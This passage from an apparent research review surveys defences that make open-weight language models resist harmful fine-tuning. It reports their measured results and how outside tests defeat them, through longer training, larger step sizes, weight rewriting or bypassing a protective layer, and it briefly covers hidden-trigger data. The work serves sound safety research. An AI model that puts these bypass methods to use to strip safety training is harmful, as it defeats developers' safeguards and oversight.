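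½(x − 1)² + ½ × 0.001 × (y − 1)²

with both weights starting at 0. The condition number is 1,000. Yet a single step of size 1 takes x all the way to 1, and the loss falls from 0.5005 to about 0.0005. The remaining 0.1% would take thousands of steps to remove, but an attacker has no need to remove it.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, conclude that hardening also needs a plateau, meaning a region around the released weights where the gradient of the harmful loss is small. They prove a lower bound on the loss that remains after t + 1 steps, which for κ above 2 and all but the smallest step sizes has the form

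remaining loss ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3(t + 1)) × initial loss − a weighted sum of squared gradients along the path

where both losses are measured from the lowest value attainable. The bound is high only if κ is large and the gradients stay small.

A small gradient usually means that training is nearly finished, so it may seem odd that a model could have one while it is still far from harmful behaviour. It can if the surface is flat enough. For the bowl-shaped losses in their theory,

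½ × (size of the gradient)² ≥ smallest curvature × remaining loss

If the remaining loss is 2 and the gradient has size 0.1, the smallest curvature is at most 0.0025. The proofs assume a bowl-shaped loss and training on the whole dataset at every step. Real fine-tuning satisfies neither assumption.

Their method, BECON, teaches the model refusals while reshaping the harmful loss. To create the plateau, it takes a short trial step down the harmful gradient and penalizes any fall in the harmful loss. To raise the condition number, it splits the harmful examples into groups, then shrinks the smallest group gradient and enlarges the largest. These two aims partly conflict, since the plateau requires all harmful gradients to be small. An ablation suggests that the plateau matters more. After Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 20% harmful and the rest school mathematics,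 the model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious requests without hardening, 20.1% with the condition-number terms alone, 10.4% with the plateau alone and 3.7% with both.

A mixed dataset like this is a good test of selectivity, because the model has to resist the harmful examples while learning from the useful ones in a single training run. Mathematics accuracy in the same run rose from 10.9% to 15.4%. When Gemma-2-9B was trained to sort news stories by topic, the harmful share fell from 39.9% to 4.2% and accuracy stayed at about 84%. BECON's objective has no term that protects useful learning, so the selectivity comes entirely from measuring the gradients on harmful data.

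When the attacker trains on harmful data alone, the protection is temporary. The table shows the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that were harmful after different numbers of passes through this data, with TAR and representation noising for comparison.

| Passes through the data | TAR | Representation noising | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
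| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

Multiplying the step size by five had a similar effect, taking BECON from 1.0% to 34.3%. Nguyen and colleagues say that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, so it offers resistance in the weak sense. This is likely because the bound depends on the gradients along the whole training path, while the developer can flatten only the region around the released weights. Once training leaves that region, the method does nothing to keep it slow.

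The hardened model learned most harmless tasks well. After benign fine-tuning, it scored 93.5% on judging the sentiment of film reviews (93.9% for an ordinary model) and 88.5% on news topics (84.1%). On school mathematics it scored 16.0%, about an eighth lower than the ordinary model's 18.2%. Before any fine-tuning, hardening had left its general knowledge almost unchanged but lowered its scores by 4.6 points on a set of science questions and 3.7 on a test of everyday reasoning. The trainability condition also depends on how many steps the model took to reach its final scores after fine-tuning.

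### Sealing the gates

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to stop a model from learning facts that it doesn't yet know. They first tested methods that train a model not to produce such facts, and found that the model could still learn them. They gave each trained model the same fine-tuning on facts about twenty invented authors and measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model needs to see less of an answer to complete the rest. It rose from 0.112 to 0.326 for the model trained with NPO, and from 0.032 to 0.257 for the one trained with RMU.

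Their own method uses the gates in a language model's layers. A gate takes a weighted sum u of its inputs h and passes it through a curve, here one called SiLU:

φ(u) = u / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The gradient for the gate's weights is c × φ′(u) × h, where c is the factor that comes from the rest of the network. The slope φ′ is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.0004 at u = −10, so pushing u from 0 to −10 shrinks the gradient through that gate more than a thousandfold.

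The method has three steps. The developer first trains a disposable copy of the model on sample data from the forbidden subject and records which gates open wider. The developer then selects the layers and gates with the largest increases. Finally, starting again from the original weights, the developer trains the model so that these gates have strongly negative inputs whenever it reads forbidden material. A penalty on

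max(0, u − τ)²

does this, where τ is a negative threshold. Two further terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ones.

Li and colleagues had evidence that the gates they select matter. Ranking gates by how much they changed on the sample data predicted which ones would change on the attacker's data, with a rank correlation of 0.617. But when they blocked all updates through the top 10% of gates in every layer, the model still learned about three quarters as much as before. Most of the learning could happen without those gates, as it could without the frozen units and weights in the previous section.

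The results depend heavily on how well the developer guessed the attacker's data. The table shows extraction strength, in per cent, after five passes through the forbidden facts. The developer used different facts about the same authors in the middle column, and the same facts as the attacker in the last column.

| Model | Not hardened | Hardened, different facts | Hardened, same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
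| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 19.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

Hardening cut the score by about half or more in every model when the facts were the same. With different facts, it helped moderately in three models, barely in one and not at all in two, including the largest Qwen model. Rosati and colleagues' generalization condition requires this kind of transfer, and the two datasets here were as similar as they could reasonably be.

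To test whether hardened models could still be trained, Li and colleagues fine-tuned three of the smaller ones on economics. After two passes, the hardened models' loss was within 0.005 of that of unhardened models. They had started with a higher loss, so they learned at least as much. But economics has little to do with the lives of invented authors, so almost any selective method should pass this test.

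### Blocking gradients from harmful examples

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) take a more direct approach, in which harmful training examples produce no update. They insert a fixed layer after the model's last ordinary layer. The developer runs harmful examples through the model, collects the resulting internal states h, and looks for directions that none of these states use. A matrix W keeps only the part of a state in those directions, so hW is zero or nearly zero for harmful examples.

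Suppose states have two coordinates and every harmful example lies along the first. W then keeps only the second coordinate. A harmful state such as (3, 0) gives hW = (0, 0), so the ratio ‖hW‖/‖h‖ is 0. A safe state such as (3, 1) gives hW = (0, 1) and a ratio of about 0.32. A threshold of 0.1 separates the two.

The inserted layer outputs

y = (hWhᵀ) h

Every term of its gradient contains hW or its equivalent, so the gradient vanishes for harmful examples. Since this layer also rescales the states, a second one restores them:

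h = y × (yWyᵀ)^(−1/3)

The restoration works almost perfectly. In tests on harmless text, the restored model's most likely next word matched the original model's every time.

The same restoration weakens the mathematical explanation. Because the two layers together leave every state unchanged, the chain rule implies that they also leave the gradient unchanged, as the shrinking in one layer cancels the growth in the other. In the experiments, the blocking comes from an explicit rule that sets the gradient to zero whenever ‖hW‖/‖h‖ is at or below the threshold. The null space provides a way to recognize harmful examples, and the defence works as long as the attacker's software keeps applying the rule.

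Huang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They assume that most of the weights are open but that the provider has protected this component by some other means, and they exclude attackers who delete, bypass or retrain it. An ordinary open-weight release does not guarantee this protection.

Within those limits, the harmful rate after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples was the same as before in all six combinations of model and dataset. Without protection, the rate on the test set JailbreakBench rose from 4% to 55% for Qwen3-14B and from 1% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. But the developer had built the layer, or set its threshold, with the same data that the attacker then used, and had chosen a threshold that blocked every one of those examples. Blocked examples produce no updates, so the weights below the layer couldn't change, and the set-up almost guaranteed the result. Harmful examples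 of a different kind sometimes got past the threshold, and large enough updates from them could break the defence. The supply of unused directions is also limited. Llama-3.1-8B's states have 4,096 coordinates, so 4,096 independent harmful states would use up every direction.

### When the useful task resembles the harmful one

Hardening a model against harmful training is easier when the harmful and harmless tasks are very different, such as explicit abuse and learning French. In biology, a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may need to train a model on much the same literature. Three of the studies offer some evidence of what happens as the harmful and harmless tasks become more similar.

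ImageNet already contains several kinds of car, so learning to recognize car models is probably closer to the ImageNet task than learning to place photographs by country. Zheng and colleagues' method separated the car task from ImageNet less well than it separated the country task. They measure separation by dividing the change in κ for the harmful task by the change for the useful one. This ratio was 3.5 for cars and 8.7 for countries with ResNet18, and 34.5 and 41.3 with the vision transformer. Two datasets can't establish a trend, but the difference is in the direction the linear theory predicts.

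Huang and colleagues' gate let through every safe example when they built it from two collections of plainly harmful requests. With BeaverTails, a harder dataset, it let through only 79% for Qwen3-14B and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't report how well the models then learned a benign task. The gate blocks the safe examples whose internal states look most like harmful ones, so it would tend to block similar examples that a user added to replace them. If it blocked examples at random instead, a user could make up for a 69% pass rate with about 45% more data.

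Gradient sealing had a side effect of this kind even when the tasks were far apart. In Qwen3.5-2B, it lowered the average slope of the selected gates by about 24% on the developer's forbidden data and 23% on the attacker's, but also by 11% on ordinary material the model was supposed to keep. A gate with a strongly negative input passes almost no signal when the model is in use, just as it passes almost no gradient during training. If a useful biological task relies on the same gates for the same kind of text, the developer can't close them to an attacker without also closing them to a legitimate user.

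Two groups tested hardening on hazardous biology itself, using the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP. Nguyen and colleagues used NPO to remove the knowledge from the model Zephyr-7B, which lowered its accuracy to 26%, about the level of guessing. Three passes of relearning raised the NPO model to 51%, while the version with BECON stayed at 26%. After relearning from 60 examples, the NPO model scored 63% and the BECON version 36%. Li and colleagues started from the same model, which scored about 65% before they removed anything. After 125 steps of relearning, their sealed model scored 34.1% and a model treated with RMU, which only disrupts the model's internal states, scored 34.8%, so sealing accounted for little of the protection.

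Neither group checked whether the protected model could still learn harmless biology. Nguyen and colleagues used general encyclopedia text as the material to preserve, and Li and colleagues ran their economics test on models they had hardened against facts about invented authors. So there is evidence that hardening can slow the return of dangerous biological knowledge, and separate evidence that hardened models can learn subjects far from the forbidden one. There is no evidence yet that a model can resist relearning dangerous biology and still learn harmless biology.

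The self-destructing models of 2022 are a reason not to rule out a model that resists only harmful training. The method separated inferring gender from inferring profession, even though both tasks used the same biographies. A network with many layers can discard the features that one task needs and keep those that the other needs, which a fixed linear model can't. This works only to the extent that the tasks need different features. Knowledge of how a particular pathogen spreads may be unnecessary for crop science but indispensable for designing a vaccine against it, so hardening would probably hinder mainly users whose work is closest to the harmful uses.

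To measure how much hardening slows harmless training, researchers could harden a model against hazardous virology and then teach it a series of harmless tasks that are less and less related to that subject: vaccine design, general microbiology, plant breeding, economics. For each task, they would compare how many steps the hardened and original models need to reach the same score, using the best step size for each model. If the hardened model needs extra steps only for the most closely related tasks, the slowdown is local. If it also needs them for economics, premise 4 is much more plausible than the present results suggest.

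## Independent tests and mathematical limits of resistance

Most of the results in the previous section came from the teams that designed the defences, and those teams also chose the attacks, the training settings and the measures of success. Other researchers have since tested some of the best-known defences under tougher conditions, and a few have studied how much resistance is mathematically possible.

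*A Few Steps Further* (2026) defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable. A defence can therefore succeed either by preventing compliance or by making a model trained to comply too incoherent to be useful. But legitimate users also need a capable model after training, so a defence that wrecks the model under any training stops them as well.

### One test for many defences

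*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened and released. The team tried nine kinds of tampering. Six used fine-tuning on harmful data, two used fine-tuning on ordinary book text, and one altered the model's internal representations while it ran.

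For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, they tried 40 combinations of training settings. They discarded any run that lowered the model's score by more than a tenth on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten possible answers per question, and kept the most harmful of the rest. An automated judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

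Limiting how much ability the model can lose makes the test more realistic. Without that limit, the search for the most harmful settings lowered Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%. A model this impaired may agree to every request but still be of little help to an attacker.

Even with the limit, at least one kind of tampering pushed every model's harmfulness above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90. Most of the hardened models did no better. CRL, which changes how a model represents harmful requests, had a worst case of 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended Llama model. TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, lowered the worst case to about 0.76.

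After malicious tampering, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. A second automated judge scored its average harmfulness at 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on the judge.

In the same experiment, ordinary safety training added little resistance. After malicious tampering, the base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B both refused about 10% of harmful requests. The chat version was slightly more harmful because its training in following instructions survived the tampering, which made its answers more specific and convincing. But post-training can sometimes leave a little resistance behind. After the same tampering, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 chat model had an average harmfulness of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base version.

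Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences themselves, to Llama-3-8B, its chat version and Qwen3-8B. On the chat version and on Qwen3-8B, four of the seven left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's score. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama chat model and had no effect on the other two models.

This second comparison is a little unfair to the defences, because the team used default settings and some of the defences were designed for weaker attacks. The team also tuned two of them against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and data that were only 2% harmful. One of these, Booster, trains a model so that a single harmful training step has less effect. After the weak attack, tuned Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against full-strength fine-tuning,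 harmfulness was at least 0.82 for both defences, tuned or not.

All of these models are small. In preliminary runs with fewer kinds of attack, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to help.

### Utility and trainability

The released TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, while the undefended model and the CRL model both scored about 45%. Part of the gap is due to format, since the TAR model left out the letter of its chosen answer in 22% of its responses. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model mark the answers by content, the score rose about six points to 24%, though elsewhere in the paper they attribute eight points to format. Most of the loss is real either way, and TAR's designers had reported a drop from 67.3% to 54.7% on an older version of the exam.

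The low starting score also affects what counts as a successful attack on TAR. In the test, an attack could lower the defended model's score by up to a tenth and still succeed, so a tampered TAR model needed to score only about 16%. Such a model would probably be less useful to an attacker than a tampered copy of the original. If so, some of TAR's protection comes from damage that also affects every other user.

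Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, appeared to reduce performance even more. They lowered the two Llama models' scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, slightly worse than guessing. Average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70.

These scores are weaker evidence about the defences than they seem. CTRL rewrites training data before fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned the Llama chat model on the same mixture of data without the rewriting, its score fell to 3%, so the rewriting did not cause CTRL's low score. The T-Vaccine model often copied a worked example from the exam instructions, and it refused too often when there were none. Its designers had measured ability only after fine-tuning the model on ordinary tasks, and may never have meant people to use it as released.

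All the exam scores measure utility, not trainability. A model that fails an exam because it keeps copying examples might stop doing so after a few steps of training and then learn normally, which is roughly what T-Vaccine tested for.

TAR's poor exam score suggests the model is less useful, but it isn't evidence that protecting a model must make it less adaptable. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned every model on book text, then recorded how harmful the models became and how much general ability they lost. They didn't record how well the models had learned the text, which would have helped test whether protection reduces adaptability.

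A small extension of the benchmark would fill the gap by counting the steps each hardened model needs to learn a few harmless tasks. The benign user should get the same 40 attempts to find good settings as the attacker, because a hardened model may need unusual settings to learn anything.

### Why reported resistance shrinks

Casper and colleagues note in their review that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams test them. Hossain and colleagues repeat this comparison with both figures in steps, but the review gives the first figure in examples, and one step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps process 4,800 examples. Some of the apparent drop in resistance may therefore come from the change of units, although 4,800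 examples is still far fewer than tens of thousands.

Casper and colleagues add that methods that withstand longer training tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. They also doubt that the number of training steps matters much to an attacker, since even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Designers and independent testers get different results partly because they use different training settings. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retested nine versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology. They retrained each version on that subject with several step sizes, for up to 510 steps, and recorded when its accuracy on test questions passed 60%. The table gives the results for the ordinary model and three of the nine versions.

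| Model | Steps to pass 60%, smallest step size | Steps to pass 60%, largest step size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 93 | 10 |
| RMU | not reached (55.8%) | 23 |
| Representation noising | not reached (46.8%) | 33 |
| TAR | not reached (30.7%) | 66 |

Seven of the nine versions never reached 60% with the smallest step size, but all nine passed it within 66 steps with the largest. A designer who tested only small step sizes could honestly have reported that the defence held throughout training.

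I would not read the table as showing that the defences did nothing, though.

At every step size where both models reached 60%, the TAR model needed roughly three to seven times as many steps as the ordinary model. Some of that difference is because the ordinary model started higher, scoring 48% before retraining compared with 29% for the TAR model.

### Slowing all training at once

Rosati and colleagues then looked for a provable defence and considered three ways to slow training. A developer could trap the model in a bad valley of the loss surface, but such valleys are rare in large networks and hard to find. Moving the model far from harmful weight settings has worked badly in practice, since a pretrained model starts close to good settings for almost any task. The remaining option is to change the curvature of the loss surface.

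Let L be the largest curvature that training can meet, and let D be the distance from the starting weights to the place where training ends. Standard theory guarantees that gradient descent brings the size of the gradient down to ε within

(L × D / ε)² steps

For bowl-shaped losses, a faster method known as Nesterov acceleration gets the loss within ε of its minimum in about

√(2L × D² / ε) steps

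If L rises a hundredfold, the first number rises 10,000-fold and the second tenfold. Both formulas give a time by which training will have finished, though it may finish much sooner. They show that high curvature can slow training, but not that it must.

A developer can control L because the layers of a network multiply one another. For example, in the two-weight network from earlier, with loss (uv − 1)², the largest curvature at any perfect solution is 2(u² + v²). The settings (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute the same function, but the largest curvature is 4 at the first and about 20,000 at the second. The limit on the step size therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.0001.

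The other weights in a larger network then train more slowly. Suppose the loss has curvature 4 along one of them. With a step size of 1/4, gradient descent closes the whole gap to that weight's optimal value in one step. If the steep direction forces the step size down to 1/20,000, closing 90% of the same gap takes about 11,500 steps.

For real networks, Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound of the form

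largest curvature ≥ a × s × c × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

Here s is the largest factor by which a chosen table of weights can stretch any input, a and c are similar factors from the rest of the network, and the two angles measure how well these parts line up. Raising s raises the bound in proportion. If the parts are badly out of line, a cosine is close to zero and the bound is weak.

Their method, spectral deformation, greatly increases s in a few tables of weights and compensates for the change elsewhere, so that the model's outputs stay the same. Even when the team multiplied the largest stretches by a billion, no score on five utility benchmarks changed by more than a point.

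However, at the strongest setting in their main experiments, every attempt to train an 8-billion-weight Llama model on hazardous biology or harmful conversations collapsed by the first check, after ten steps, regardless of step size. The team defined collapse as a doubling of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also collapsed under LoRA once the deformation was strong enough. Weaker deformation gave unreliable protection and sometimes made harmful training faster.

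Rosati and colleagues count a collapsed model as a successful defence, which fits the idea that an attacker wants a model that works. But they acknowledge that the deformation prevents training on any kind of data, so a user teaching the model French would run into the same problem as an attacker.

One of their experiments comes close to showing this directly. They took an image generator that other researchers had made unable to imitate Van Gogh and tried to teach it the style again. The unprotected generator relearned the style within ten passes through the training images. The deformed one had not relearned it after fifty, and under some of the strongest settings it produced only black pictures. Teaching an image generator a painter's style is a popular and mostly harmless way to customize it.

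Here resistance made the model less adaptable without reducing its utility, so a developer who looked only at benchmark scores would miss the trade-off. But the trade-off arises because the method slows all further training. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later work could limit the effect to particular data, as Zheng and colleagues tried to do with condition numbers.

### How far the limit reaches

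The paper's main negative result is that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can restore normal training with effort that grows only linearly with the size of the model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such defences can discourage people with little skill or computing power but would not stop a state that wanted to build weapons.

They still see a use for these defences when nobody is attacking, for example to keep users from removing refusals by accident. That seems right only for models that nobody is supposed to fine-tune. A company that wants customers to adapt its model gains little from a defence that avoids such accidents by blocking adaptation.

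The limit covers defences that slow training by raising the largest curvature while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged. A companion theorem shows that if the inputs are bounded and the network's other components are well behaved, only the weights can raise the curvature without limit. Every defence of this type therefore has to change the weights and can be reversed in the same way.

In places the paper extends the limit to any method that tries to delay harmful training, but its own measurements don't support that. TAR, representation noising and the other earlier defences do not work by raising the largest curvature. They failed in tests, but the paper says in an appendix that its theory does not rule them out as a class.

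The theorem's definitions also cover only methods that slow training on all data. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to selective methods, such as Zheng and colleagues', or to methods that remove or withhold information, which have their own limits.

*Safety Anchor* (2026) separately argues against defences that block particular directions of harmful learning. It claims that the harmful gradient spreads over so much of the weight space that training can always find another direction, at right angles to the blocked ones, that still leads to harmful behaviour. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' result that freezing weights failed to protect refusals. The argument is a reason to doubt defences that block a small, fixed set of directions, but it gives no reason to think that such blocking would hurt useful learning, which presumably has other directions available too.

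### Failed resistance and costly resistance

Three claims are easy to confuse: that no known defence holds, that one class of defences cannot hold, and that every defence must make a model less adaptable.

There is good evidence that no known defence holds against an attacker with full control of the weights. The earlier defences failed when outsiders tuned the attacks, and the limit theorem shows that spectral deformation, which survived ordinary training, can also be defeated. The tests left out some of the newest defences, but the one by Huang and colleagues needs a layer that the attacker cannot remove, and BECON wears off with longer training. A better defence could still change this conclusion.

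The theorem supports the stronger claim that defences raising curvature for all data cannot hold against a knowledgeable opponent. Better engineering might make the attack harder, but the opponent could still succeed as long as the theorem's assumptions apply.

Neither finding shows that every defence must reduce adaptability. CRL left the Llama model's exam score unchanged but gave almost no protection against malicious training, and a failed defence can't show how much an effective one would reduce adaptability. Spectral deformation does show a trade-off, but the method doesn't distinguish harmful data from useful data.

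Casper and colleagues leave open whether methods applied after pretraining face a fundamental limit in removing unwanted knowledge. Such a limit would restrict how resistant these methods can make a model, but it would not show that resistance and adaptability are opposed. Showing that would require a proof that any change to a model that slows harmful learning also slows useful learning, even if the change is aimed only at harmful data. The closest result is the bound for linear models in the previous section, which forces the two condition numbers to be equal only when the harmful and useful data have the same covariance.

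## Filtered pretraining data and provider-run fine-tuning

The defences tested so far mostly try to make a model's weights resist change. Two other approaches leave the weights just as easy to change. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of pretraining, so an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of uncovering what it already knows. Or a provider can keep the weights on its own machines and control how each customer's fine-tuning runs.

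### Leaving the knowledge out

According to premise 1, fine-tuning takes few resources because pretraining has already supplied the abilities it needs. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to create an exception for one subject, biology that could help someone build a weapon.

A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, and the filter kept them without further checks. The strict version of the filter removed the remaining 8.4%. A milder version did the same for most of pretraining, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The milder version removed 5.0% of the documents in that stage, compared with 9.4% for the strict version. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing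 power used for training.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. It did not train them to follow instructions or refuse requests, so they had no refusal behavior to lose, and the experiment therefore tests missing knowledge rather than shallow safety.

A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio, the usual multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, without knowing the subject, because the longest answer is right 46% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They showed no visible loss in common sense, reading comprehension or the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology and medical genetics.

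The filtered models also resisted harmful fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the hazardous subject, more than ten times as long as the post-training defences lasted. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a lot. They expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

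They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge afterward, but it soon came back in models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal response to harmful text. The test provides little evidence of how easily the models can be trained, because it measured their hazardous knowledge and not how well they learned from the articles.

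There is no obvious reason why a model trained on little text about pathogens should be slow to learn French. But the filter removes material that a vaccine researcher may need. The researcher could still put the relevant papers in the prompt, since the filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. This ability to use supplied passages is a weakness in a downloadable model, because an attacker can supply them too. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company hosting the model could benefit from it by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

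Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as complying with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering can reduce what a model can reveal once its refusals are removed, but it can't make the refusals harder to remove.

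### One function, many sets of weights

In an October 2026 reply, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argue that missing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. Their smallest example is a model that multiplies its input by a single weight, a. The input is +1 or −1, and the model should return it unchanged. At a = 0 the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the right answer. But the loss is ½(a − 1)², so one step of gradient descent with step size 1 takes a to 1, where the model is perfect.

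Two models with identical outputs can differ in how easily they learn. For example, a model with two weights, a and b, that outputs abx for an input x will always output 0 if (a, b) is (0, 1) or (0, 0). One gradient step of size 1 from (0, 1) solves the task, but a model that starts at (0, 0) never learns, because both gradients are zero.

Rewriting a network's weights can change how fast it learns without changing what it reveals, as with the deformed models in the previous section. A guarantee based only on missing information therefore has to hold for every version of the model:

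guaranteed number of steps ≤ steps needed by the fastest version

The team tried this on the models O'Brien and colleagues released. They rewrote the strictly filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly, without changing either model's outputs. They then trained each version on hazardous biology three times, for 293 updates each time.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% on training data | Final accuracy, training data | Final accuracy, held-out data |
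|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewritten filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training data. The rewritten unfiltered model learned more slowly than the filtered model as released, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous documents. So a difference in learning speed between two released models is weak evidence about the knowledge either one contains.

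The evidence on whether filtering gives any protection is thinner. Held-out accuracy is the better sign of regained knowledge, because a model can do well on its training data by memorizing them, and the filtered model was still six points behind on held-out accuracy. With three runs each and a spread of up to five points, that gap could be real or due to chance. The comparison is also uneven because the filtered model was rewritten for speed and the unfiltered one was not. By the paper's own reasoning, each model should be judged at its fastest, and a fast version of the unfiltered model might pull ahead again. Results from 293 updates also can't show what would happen over 10,000.

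In the paper's introduction, Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance once one allows for rewriting. In the discussion, they make a narrower claim, that their result limits what missing information can certify on its own. They say this doesn't show that filtering is useless, since it may slow an attack in other ways. The experiments support the narrower claim.

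### Suppression during pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have answered the reply publicly as of early December 2026. The closest later work tries to strengthen filtering rather than respond to the reply. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about a billion weights and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most heavily medical documents, up to 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

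They measured resistance by how much medical research text a model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the results for the largest models. The middle columns show how much higher each model's loss on the correct answers to test questions was than the unfiltered model's, before any fine-tuning. RMU is the unlearning method from earlier sections, applied here to the filtered model after pretraining.

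| Method | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Medical text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Relearning took about 20 times as much text with suppression as with filtering alone, and suppression added only 0.15 to the loss on biology, the subject closest to medicine. RMU damaged biology more but barely slowed relearning. Stronger protection therefore doesn't always require more damage to related skills.

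The advantage over filtering grew with size, from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, although Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest. Even there, it amounts to only about two million tokens, which is very little text. The figure for filtering alone, 0.10 million tokens, is far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, while WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts. The point about rewriting also applies here, since the count of 2.09 million is for the weights as trained, and a version of the same model that learns faster might need fewer tokens.

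The biology column measures only utility. Testing trainability would require fine-tuning the suppressed model on biology and checking whether it learns as fast as the unfiltered one. This experiment would be easy to run because the models are small and medicine is not dangerous.

### Holding the first tokens steady

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can change the training procedure instead of the model. As part of their work on token depth, Qi and colleagues designed a loss to keep the first few tokens close to the original model's choices. They reasoned that this should preserve refusals if refusals depend mostly on those tokens.

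Their loss multiplies the usual gradient at each token by

2 / (1 + rᵝ)

Here r is the token's probability in the model being trained divided by its probability in the original model, and β sets how strict the limit is. At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and training proceeds as usual. The factor shrinks as the token becomes more likely. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

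Suppose the second token of a compliant answer to a harmful request starts with a probability of one in a million. Once training has raised it to one in 10,000, r is 100 and the factor is 2/10,001, or about 0.0002. Learning at that position has almost stopped, though the model is still very unlikely to produce the token. Later in the answer, where β is 0.1, the same hundredfold rise leaves a factor of 0.77. A benign task often needs an opening that was already fairly likely under the original model. A token that starts at 10% has to rise only fivefold to reach 50%, where the factor is still 0.08. This may be why the limit interferes more with harmful than with useful training.

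The table compares ordinary and constrained fine-tuning on two chat models. It shows the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning on the harmful datasets, and the task score for the benign ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Measure | Llama-2-7B, ordinary → constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B, ordinary → constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Harmful answers | 88.9% → 4.6% | 81.6% → 1.9% |
| Full obedience | Harmful answers | 79.5% → 8.1% | 83.6% → 9.1% |
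| Hidden trigger, trigger present | Harmful answers | 90.9% → 10.9% | 82.3% → 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | Task score | 51.7 → 50.1 | 51.5 → 51.9 |
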